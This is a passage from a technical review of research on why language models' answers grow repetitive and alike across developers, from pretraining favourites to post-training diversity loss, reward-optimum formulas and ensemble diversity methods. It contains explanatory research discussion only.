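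An example can also change a model's answers without appearing in them. In a version of the experiment that updated all of the model's weights, one example comparing nostalgia to a cupcake cut the share of answers using photographs from 79% to 32%, even though no answer mentioned a cupcake.

The experiments used one base model and a tiny dataset, and the researchers tested repetition only for time. The model they selected had also trained on the data 14 times over, so a single example had more influence than it might seem. Commercial developers use far larger datasets, in which the same idea could easily recur more than seven times.

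### Do base models have favourites?

Fortier and colleagues also prompted three base models directly. When they gave Llama 3.1 only the start of a sentence to complete, its images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might, made all three models more repetitive. These were their favourites, with the share of answers that used each one:

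| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Base models can be about as repetitive as chatbots, but different base models don't always repeat the same thing. The most common image for doubt is the same in all three models, as is the most common image for language. For time, Olmo and Qwen would produce the same image in at least 65% of cases, while Llama and Olmo would do so in at most 24%.

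Olmo's favourite metaphor also seems to change in post-training. The paper prints one metaphor for time from each of the 12 post-trained versions of Olmo and Tülu, and all 12 use a river. If that is typical, post-training moved Olmo from the thief to the river, so that it matched models built on Llama. But the prompts were different, and a base model's favourite depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers first showed a base model three well-known metaphors, 82% of its metaphors for time used a river, compared with 27% when the examples were less conventional.

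After the fine-tuning that taught only the format, Llama's favourites also differed from those in the table on three topics: nostalgia became a photograph, language a map and hope a compass. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models hold several competing associations, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data can bring out different ones. If so, pretraining supplies the associations and later training helps determine which one the model favours.

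Recent base models may also have learned some of these preferences from chatbots. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions and worked answers. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier Qwen chatbots to write some of its pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suspect that similar text explains why Qwen3 needs less prompting to become repetitive. A habit found in a new base model could therefore have started in an older model's post-training.

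It isn't clear what in pretraining produces the favourites. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that corpus frequency alone doesn't predict them, which counts against the simplest data explanation, that models repeat what appears most often in their training data. They suggest that convergence may arise from the training objective. But they didn't vary the pretraining objective or corpus, and the favourites could depend on other properties of the text, such as the contexts in which a metaphor appears.

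### How much variety does post-training remove?

Several studies compare base models with finished ones and attribute the sameness to post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 200 questions from both the base and chatbot versions of Qwen3-14B, then grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the chatbot's into 3.58. The paper concludes that post-training, not pretraining, causes the loss of variety. However, if a base model's variety depends on how it is prompted, testing a single way of prompting can't establish that conclusion.

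*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) partly answers that objection. It prompted Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories in several ways, and each time the finished models' stories were less varied than the base models'. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety by how hard it is for a model to predict each new answer from the previous ones. In Olmo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, variety by this measure fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR.

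Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested whether the loss depends on the training data or on the method. They compared three lines of models that all descend from the 7B Olmo 3 base model:

- Think, which reasons before it answers, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its SFT answers came from only two teacher models.
- Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
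- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO, and reinforcement learning began from the base model.

Diversity here is the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, excluding any reasoning text. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code and stories. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
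| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in SFT, while about a third of Instruct's came in DPO. Since both went through the same sequence of methods, Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the data. Answers from two teachers cover a narrow range, and a model trained to imitate them becomes narrow too, which leaves little for DPO to remove. Instruct's broader examples left more variety after SFT, and DPO removed much of it.

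Instruct's training started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Diversity therefore fell from 100% to 38% in Think's SFT, rose to 62% in Instruct's SFT, which used broader data, and then fell to 39% and 34%. So SFT can reduce variety or restore some of it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that SFT has no built-in bias towards sameness and can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its target data.

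Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on more teacher models to increase variety. But Jiang and colleagues warn that using several teachers adds less variety than developers may expect, because different models already give similar answers.

### Is there a common floor?

Think and Instruct lost diversity at different stages but ended at similar levels. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data composition determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up. They think developers would need to change the training algorithm to raise that final level.

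The evidence for the timing is stronger than the evidence for the floor. Think and Instruct share a base model, a first round of SFT and a pool of DPO prompts. Their similar endpoints could come from this shared material as easily as from shared methods. RL-Zero avoided the floor, but it skipped both the data and the objectives of SFT and DPO. It was also much weaker, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

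Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and below 10% for one set of programming problems. In programming, then, a model can look less diverse mainly because it writes fewer programs that don't work.

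Karouzos and colleagues also tried to restore diversity by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this didn't work, and conclude that the sameness comes from the models' weights, not the format. But their detailed results show that the diversity of the final Think model's Reddit summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also rose on both sets of news articles, although the summaries of one set became much worse. Format therefore seems to matter for some tasks, as it did for the base models' metaphors.

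### Elias the lighthouse keeper

The metaphor experiments suggest that post-training mostly strengthens existing favourites. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) describe an apparent counterexample in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* They collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using simple requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88% contained at least one of just 11 words. Over half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias.

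They then looked for these words in recent novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four model families with public data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Recent novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

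The names are far more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, which suggests they come from post-training. The share of stories containing any of the 11 words also rises with each stage's data, from 3.0% for SFT to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Many of the preferred answers in Olmo 3's DPO data came from another company's model, so the name Elias may have come from distillation.

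Frequency can't be the whole explanation here either. Only about 3,000 of Olmo 3's 79,000 post-training stories contain one of the words, and many of the others are fan fiction or adult stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the lighthouse stories as a safe choice. The comparison may also be too broad. Someone who asks for fan fiction names the characters, so such stories may have little influence on what a model writes when the request specifies nothing. Stories written for equally vague requests would be a better comparison.

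The two studies don't necessarily conflict. "Elias" is a rare but plausible name, unlike a sandwich as an image for time. Also, 3,000 examples are far more than the seven that were enough for the food image.

### Do two models grow more alike during post-training?

The stories show that models from different developers share habits, but not how the similarity between models changes during training. Qiu and colleagues measured this by comparing the answers of the 7B Olmo 3 and 8B Tülu 3 models to 263 requests at matching training stages. The average embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Their wording and the content of individual sentences also became more alike.

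By the end of RLVR, the two models differed more than they had after SFT in how often they used headings, stock openings and stock closings, though their use of list items had become more similar. So preference training can bring the content of two models' answers closer while making their presentation more distinct.

Part of the fall in distance must come from each model repeating itself more. With vectors of length 1, an exact relation separates the two effects. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the average cosine distances within models A and B for one request, $D_{AB}$ the average distance between them, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ the averages of their answer vectors. Then

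$$D_{AB}=\frac{D_A+D_B}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2.$$

The first term falls when the models become more repetitive, and the second falls only when their average answers move closer together. Fortier and colleagues found that the first term fell by 0.064 during DPO for Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. In the other study, the between-model distance fell by 0.080 in the same stage. The two studies used different embedding models and different requests, so one can't simply subtract these figures. But they suggest that much of the apparent convergence comes from each model becoming more repetitive on its own.

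The two pipelines also come from the same institute and may share prompts, preference data and design choices. Models from two competing companies might converge less during DPO, or even diverge. The result does not separate the effects of data and objective either, because DPO introduced a new objective and new pairs of answers at the same time.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A crossed experiment can compare the influence of the two stages more directly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

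Models with the same base model had more similar bias scores than models with the same fine-tuning data. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 if they shared a base and 1.33 if they didn't, a difference of 0.15. For fine-tuning data, the averages were 1.24 and 1.28, a difference of only 0.05 before rounding. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

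This is good evidence that pretraining has effects that later SFT doesn't erase, but the groups overlapped heavily. The main experiment also trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed, which may have biased the result towards pretraining. It included no preference optimisation, the stage in which Olmo and Tülu moved closest together.

Pretraining can also differ in several ways at once. OLMo and T5 have different corpora and architectures, and T5 learned by filling in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. Llama 2 and Mistral both learned by predicting the next token, so base models can have different effects even when they share an objective. The obvious remaining possibility is that their corpora differ, but their developers haven't disclosed them.

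Other shared biases seem to appear mainly in post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that base models almost never followed cues that can sway a chatbot's answer, such as a user suggesting a particular option.

### Which results are about similarity between models?

The studies conflict less once one separates repetition from similarity:

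| Study | Compared | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues, stages and added metaphors | Answers by one model | Within-model repetition |
| Fortier and colleagues, base models | Favourite images of three models | Mainly repetition, but the favourites can also be compared between models |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 16 answers by one model | Within-model repetition |
| *The Alignment Tax*, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* and *I've Seen How This Goes* | Answers by one model | Within-model repetition |
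| Hamilton and Mimno | Words common to four developers' models | Between-model similarity, without a score for each pair |
| Qiu and colleagues, stages | Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 | Between-model similarity |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Bias scores of fine-tuned models | Between-model similarity |

The evidence suggests that both stages make a model repeat itself. Base models already have favourite answers that a suitable prompt can bring out, and post-training makes models give these answers without such a prompt. The SFT data affects how narrow the answers become. There is less evidence on why different models resemble each other. Base models from different developers share some favourites but not others, and in the only measurement across stages, two related models became more similar during DPO.

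Preference data could link the pretraining and post-training explanations. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that base models already consider likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would still favour conventional answers, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't change that.

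Preference training could make models agree even if their base versions had different favourites. Suppose that after pretraining, one base model describes time as a river in 10% of its answers and another does so in 60%. If raters share a taste for the image and preference training multiplies its odds by ten in both models, the shares rise to 53% and 94%, making the river the most common image in both.

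Elias doesn't fit this account so easily, because the name is rare in both novels and web fiction. A direct test would be to remove the roughly 3,000 stories with lighthouse vocabulary from Olmo 3's post-training data, retrain the model from the same base, and see whether Elias still appears.

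## What does training on rewards do to differences between models?

If raters generally prefer the river image and training multiplies its odds by the same factor in two models, it can become the most likely choice in both. This multiplication follows from the objective developers commonly maximise in reward training. The formula for it also shows when such training makes models differ more.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

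For a given prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives this answer before reward training, and $\pi(y)$ the probability afterwards. Training aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second penalizes KL divergence from the old model. As in DPO, a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it started.

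*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best possible $\pi$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every answer, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

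$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right comes from the starting model and doesn't depend on the reward. The second comes from the reward and grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so the first term reflects all the earlier training data.

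### An example with three answers

Suppose base model A gives three possible answers with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and base model B gives the same answers with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.30. This measure is 0 for identical models and 1 for models with no answer in common.

Now both models receive a reward of 1 for the first answer and 0 for the others, with $\beta=0.25$. The formula multiplies the first probability by $e^{4}\approx 54.6$ and then rescales all the probabilities. Model A then gives the first answer with probability $27.3/(27.3+0.5)=0.98$, and model B with probability $10.9/(10.9+0.8)=0.93$. The total variation falls to 0.05, and the chance that the two models give the same answer rises from 29% to 92%.

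If instead two copies of model A are rewarded for different answers, one for the first and the other for the third, their total variation rises from 0 to 0.94. The effect of $\beta$ is clearest when both cases are side by side:

| $\beta$ | Different base models, same reward | Same base model, different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
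| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With a small $\beta$, the reward almost entirely determines the models' answers. But a weak shared reward ($\beta=1$) makes the models slightly less alike than they were before training. The odds of the first answer are four times as high in model A as in model B, before training and at every value of $\beta$. This fourfold difference in odds is a large difference in probability when the probabilities are middling, but a small one when both models give that answer nearly all the time.

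Differences between the base models also persist among answers that earn the same reward. Suppose the first and third answers both earn 1 and the second earns 0. Model A then gives the first answer 71% of the time and the third 28%, and model B does the reverse. Their total variation has risen from 0.30 to 0.43, because training has removed the one answer that both gave equally often. In mathematics, where a checker typically tests only the final result, two models could therefore agree on every result and still differ in their methods and wording.

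### Does the objective cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few answers when many would be equally good. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that it often follows from the objective itself, even with perfect optimisation. One cause is that an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. At a commonly used $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started out equally probable. The other cause is that answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so if the starting model strongly favoured one of them, the trained model does too. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes how probability depends on reward, but answers with equal rewards still keep their relative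 probabilities.

To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the starting model already preferred.

This confirms the collapse but doesn't fit the formula very well. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so the less likely number should neither disappear nor become the more likely one. The steps of training plausibly explain the mismatch. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, each step raises the score of a rewarded answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. The more common of two equally good answers therefore becomes even more common, and chance can decide which one that is early in training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode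 Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, with the KL penalty only working against the collapse. If so, two copies of one model trained on the same reward can end up with opposite habits.

Collapse was much milder in a more realistic test. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chatbot requests, with another model scoring the answers. Under a standard method, diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed (4.01 to 3.96). The model was already a chatbot, so its answers may have been less varied before this training began.

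Real training can also depart from the formula by leaving out the KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Think line has none. Without the penalty, any mixture of top-scoring answers is optimal, so which mixture the model learns depends on its starting point, chance and when training stops.

### Do raters simply prefer familiar answers?

Researchers call raters' preference for conventional answers typicality bias. To measure it, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. They then checked whether raters found the answer that a base model considered more likely to be more helpful. They describe the reward as

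$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, though, so part of this preference could be for better writing.

Putting this reward into the formula gives

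$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponent on the base model's probabilities is greater than 1, so among equally useful answers, the ones the base model already favours become even more likely, which can lead to mode collapse.

But this equation doesn't explain why different models would collapse onto the same answer. Take models A and B again, with three equally useful answers, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$. If each model's reward favours the answers that are more probable under that model, A gives the first answer 78% of the time and B gives the third 78% of the time. The total variation between them rises from 0.30 to 0.73. If the reward instead reflects a sense of what is typical that all raters share, and this matches model A's probabilities, the total variation only falls to 0.27, but both models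 now prefer the first answer.

The second case seems more realistic, because raters don't see any model's probabilities. The same human ratings also gave similar values of $\alpha$ with two base models from different companies, so text that is typical under one model is probably also typical under the other to some extent. Typicality bias can therefore make models more alike through conventions that the raters, and probably the training corpora, already share.

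Some of what a model learned from its corpus remains accessible after this training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly to name a US state, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with a probability for each, the probabilities closely matched how often the states' names occur in a public pretraining corpus.

### The same reward after different pretraining

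In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) kept the reward fixed and varied the pretraining data. They trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text that included worked solutions in several recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, for example, both contain solutions written as code, but in different styles. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems, whatever the format.

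Under the same reward, each model quickly settled on a single format, but two models that began with similar mixes of formats settled on different ones. One model's pretraining included four passes over OpenMathInstruct1. At the start of reward training, 62% of its solutions were in that dataset's format and 28% were in TinyGSM's, but it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's. The other model's pretraining included eight passes, and it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start.

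The formula doesn't predict that one format will take over so completely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum for each problem keeps all correct answers in their original proportions. If both formats were equally accurate, a 62 to 28 split between them would stay the same. With a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.001, a model did keep some solutions in another format. The dominant format also varied with model size. After training on the same mixture, a 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM's code, while a one-billion-parameter model settled on solutions in ordinary language.

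The problems used in reward training also influence which reasoning habits a model keeps. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that could reason in more than one way and trained them on different mixtures of two types of problem. After training, the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. The model can therefore be learning which method works for which problem, even when the reward seems to be amplifying a habit from pretraining. Two companies that reward only correct answers could still produce models with different reasoning styles by choosing different problems.

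A difference in pretraining can stay hidden until reward training begins. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining data. One copy was trained on web text, for example, and another on text about handling harmful requests. After identical fine-tuning, these two scored within about one point of each other on refusals, knowledge and following instructions. Identical DPO training then reduced the web copy's refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the other copy's by 24.0.

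The gap also appeared when the reward was only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the safety copy lost far fewer of its refusals. We can't explain with the formula why a reward for arithmetic would affect refusals, because the formula treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and the side effects of training depend on what the model learned earlier. However, the difference nearly disappeared when the final tokens made up a much smaller share of pretraining, so it may not matter much for large commercial models.

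### Rewards can't reinforce what a model never says

According to the formula, a large enough reward can make any answer dominant unless its starting probability is exactly zero. In practice, the model has to produce the answer before it can be rewarded for it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it, while another that started at about 0.5% never learned. If a model writes 16 answers per prompt, the quotation will be missing from all of them 57% of the time when its probability is 3.5%, and 92% of the time when it is 0.5%.

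The two models also differed in size, but the researchers then changed the starting probability within a single model. Training it on the quotation first made the reward work quickly, and training it against the quotation first made the reward fail. A shared reward of this kind can therefore widen the gap between two models if one sometimes gives the rewarded answer and the other almost never does.

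Clay and colleagues report that a reward with partial credit can overcome this limit. They gave answers higher scores the fewer edits they needed to match the quotation, so the model could improve from the start. Such a reward contains the quotation, so it supplies information that would otherwise have to come from training text.

The starting model affects the result of training even when the rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the test was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. Another explanation is that a feature of the training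 method strengthens whatever tendencies a model already has, and Qwen's happen to suit mathematics. The review leaves the question open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints from different points in OLMo 2's training exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results still differed. This rules out the simplest explanation, that some models improve only because more of their randomly rewarded answers happen to be right.

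### Varying the starting model and the feedback together

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues come closer to a crossed design in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, for eight combinations. UltraFeedback emphasises following instructions and telling the truth, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF puts more weight on being harmless.

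The models then chose what a speaker would say to someone who had, for instance, baked a bad cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and making a good impression. UltraFeedback shifted both models towards being informative, and HH-RLHF generally shifted them towards being kind. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama throughout, so the feedback did not make the two models converge.

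The one exception was under PPO, a reinforcement learning method, where all four combinations used the same reward model. All four ended near 0.7 on a scale from 0 (wanting to seem kind) to 1 (wanting to seem informative). The formula predicts this convergence for a shared reward, but it appeared in only one of the measured quantities. Under DPO, which has no separate reward model, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama lower. The models trained for a single pass through the data, so the persistent differences may partly reflect how little reward training they received.

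### Reward models inherit values from their base models

The reward can also reflect a pretraining corpus, because developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

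Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love". In one case, the same developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, and the top answers were still variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The underlying language models already showed this difference before reward-model training.

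The researchers then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The gap narrowed early in training on about 77,000 preference pairs but didn't close. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were enough to largely remove it. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs. The study measures how reward models score answers, mainly one-word ones, and not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

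Part of $r(y)$ in the formula comes from the reward model's own pretraining data, so two companies could buy identical human ratings and still train towards different rewards. If companies with different ratings built their reward models on the same language model, their rewards would share that model's biases.

Christian and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. Any model B that gives some probability to the same answers as model A is the optimum of reward training that starts from A, if the reward is

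$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_B(y)}{\pi_A(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, rewards of −0.23, 0 and 0.23 for the three answers would turn model A from the earlier example exactly into model B. So without knowing how two models were trained, we can't tell from their final answers whether data or rewards made them differ.

### How similar are different companies' rewards?

Rewards for mathematics are probably the most alike, since any two correct checkers will accept the same final result. Rewards for open-ended answers depend on raters and reward models, which overlap at least among openly documented models. The reward model that Murthy and colleagues used was trained on parts of two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The Olmo team used a GPT model to judge some of its preference pairs and a Qwen model to score open-ended answers during reinforcement learning.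 These cases show how one company's preferences can influence another's model, but not how much the private preference data of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have in common.

Highly correlated rewards don't guarantee similar models. Suppose two companies start from model A. One scores the three answers 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other scores them 0.9, 0 and 1, so the correlation between their scores is 0.98. With $\beta=0.25$, the total variation between the trained models is 0.16. With $\beta=0.01$, it is almost 1, because each model nearly always gives its own company's top-scoring answer.

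## Which losses, rewards and forms of selection could keep models distinct?

Making one model's answers more varied doesn't necessarily make two models different. Suppose two models have identical preferences and name "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree. Their developers then retrain both to choose evenly among the same ten trees. The chance that both name the same tree falls from about 90% to 10%, but the models' preferences are still identical, so asking each model once is no better than asking one of them twice. If neither ever names a ginkgo, adding the second model doesn't fill that gap. Conversely, two models that each repeat the same answer every time may never match each other, as in the earlier example of the atoms and skeleton jokes.

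Most proposed methods aim to increase variety within one model, and few studies check how they affect differences between models. Variety within a model helps someone who wants fresh ideas from a single chatbot, but someone who uses one model to check another needs the two models to differ.

### A penalty for agreeing

Negative correlation learning is an exception, and an old one. Its inventors describe it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) as a way to train several networks at once so that they specialise. All the networks predict the same numbers, and the final prediction is their average. Let $f_i$ be the prediction of network $i$, $\bar f$ the average prediction and $t$ the correct value. As Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) set it out in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, each network has the loss

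$$e_i=\tfrac12(f_i-t)^2+\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\ne i}(f_j-\bar f).$$

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the sum on the right equals $-(f_i-\bar f)$, and the loss becomes

$$e_i=\tfrac12(f_i-t)^2-\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The method adjusts each network's prediction in proportion to $(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)$, treating the other networks' part of the penalty as fixed. The first term pulls the prediction towards the correct value, $t$, and the second pushes it away from the group's average, $\bar f$.

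Suppose the correct value is 10 and two networks predict 7 and 13. With $\lambda=0$, they train independently, and both move towards 10. With $\lambda=1$, the adjustment is $\bar f-t$, which is zero, so neither network changes. Each is still off by 3, but their average is exactly right. In general,

$$(\bar f-t)^2=\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-t)^2-\frac1M\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of networks. In the example, this is $9-9=0$. More disagreement therefore helps if the networks' individual errors stay the same, but pushing networks apart usually increases those errors too. Brown and colleagues show that the two terms on the right share a component, so nobody can maximise disagreement without affecting accuracy. With a suitable $\lambda$, the method clearly outperformed simple averages of independently trained networks.

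These results concern small networks that predict numbers. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik, 2020) extends the method to any loss that is smooth enough. That would include the next-token prediction loss, though the paper isn't about language models.

*The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that encouraging deep networks to disagree during training "almost always yields worse ensembles". One reason is that classifiers can't offset each other's errors the way models that predict numbers can. A number that is too high can cancel one that is too low, but no classifier can give the right answer more than 100% probability to make up for another that gives it too little. Suppose two classifiers both give the right answer a probability of 0.99. Their average is 0.99, and the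 loss is 0.01. If a penalty pushes one of them down to 0.60, the average falls to 0.795 and the loss rises to 0.23. Abe and colleagues recommend combining more accurate networks even if they are less diverse.

This is consistent with the vision experiment in which a classifier and an image-text model combined well, since those models differed because of how they were trained, not because a penalty pushed them apart. Abe and colleagues also judge ensembles by accuracy, whereas someone who wants an independent check might accept a somewhat less accurate second model if it failed on different items.

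### Preference training that keeps rare answers

Several methods are meant to keep preference training from narrowing a model's answers. One changes the direction of the KL penalty. When the model drops an answer that the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gave, the usual "reverse" penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, rises only slightly, while the "forward" penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, rises sharply. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the trained model gives the second only 1% of the time. The reverse penalty is 0.64 and the forward one is 1.61. As that 1% falls to zero, the reverse penalty approaches 0.69, while the forward one grows without limit.

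*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested a range of such penalties with DPO. The reverse penalty usually gave the best alignment with human preferences but less varied answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that the forward penalty gave the most variety in the 2023 study but reduced accuracy somewhat.

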